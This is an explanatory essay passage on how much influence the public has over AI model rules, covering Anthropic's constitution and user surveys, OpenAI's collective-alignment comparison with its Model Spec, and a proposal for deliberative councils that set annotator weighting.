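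In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer text that explains the reasons behind them (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes this text as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and credits contributions from many people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models. Anthropic also consults its users on a much larger scale than before. It asked 81,000 of them in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work (*2026 Public Benefit Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the company uses its research on users to change Claude's behaviour. But a survey of hopes and fears doesn't give participants a rule to accept or reject, so they have less direct influence than they did in the 2024 experiment.

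OpenAI has tested the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, against public opinion more directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings matched about 80 per cent of the time on average. Most of the large disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

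The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it may seem. OpenAI chose the prompts, and every participant could read English. The company acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the Spec. An average can also hide a minority that disagrees on most of the questions it cares about, and OpenAI looked mainly for changes that people across the group wanted.

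Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposals, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. There was good reason for a review, since the reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as mass manipulation. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the changes were what they had wanted. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override.

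OpenAI's staff have the final say over its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that when OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026, it described the same division of authority, in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

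The public can comment, but the company sets the agenda, approves the text and can change the rules. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the public to have more power, and at more stages. People could help decide whether to build a system at all, which data to use, how to combine annotators' labels and what goal to train for. Technical choices would often need intermediaries, such as regulators or civil society groups with the right expertise.

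Each of these decisions would need its own voting rule, and someone would have to decide how much weight each group gets. Bachmann and colleagues suggest giving that task to a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public. At present, developers often set the weights without a vote when they choose annotators. If four of every nine annotators are farmers, farmers have four-ninths of the influence on a system that may serve everyone in a river valley.
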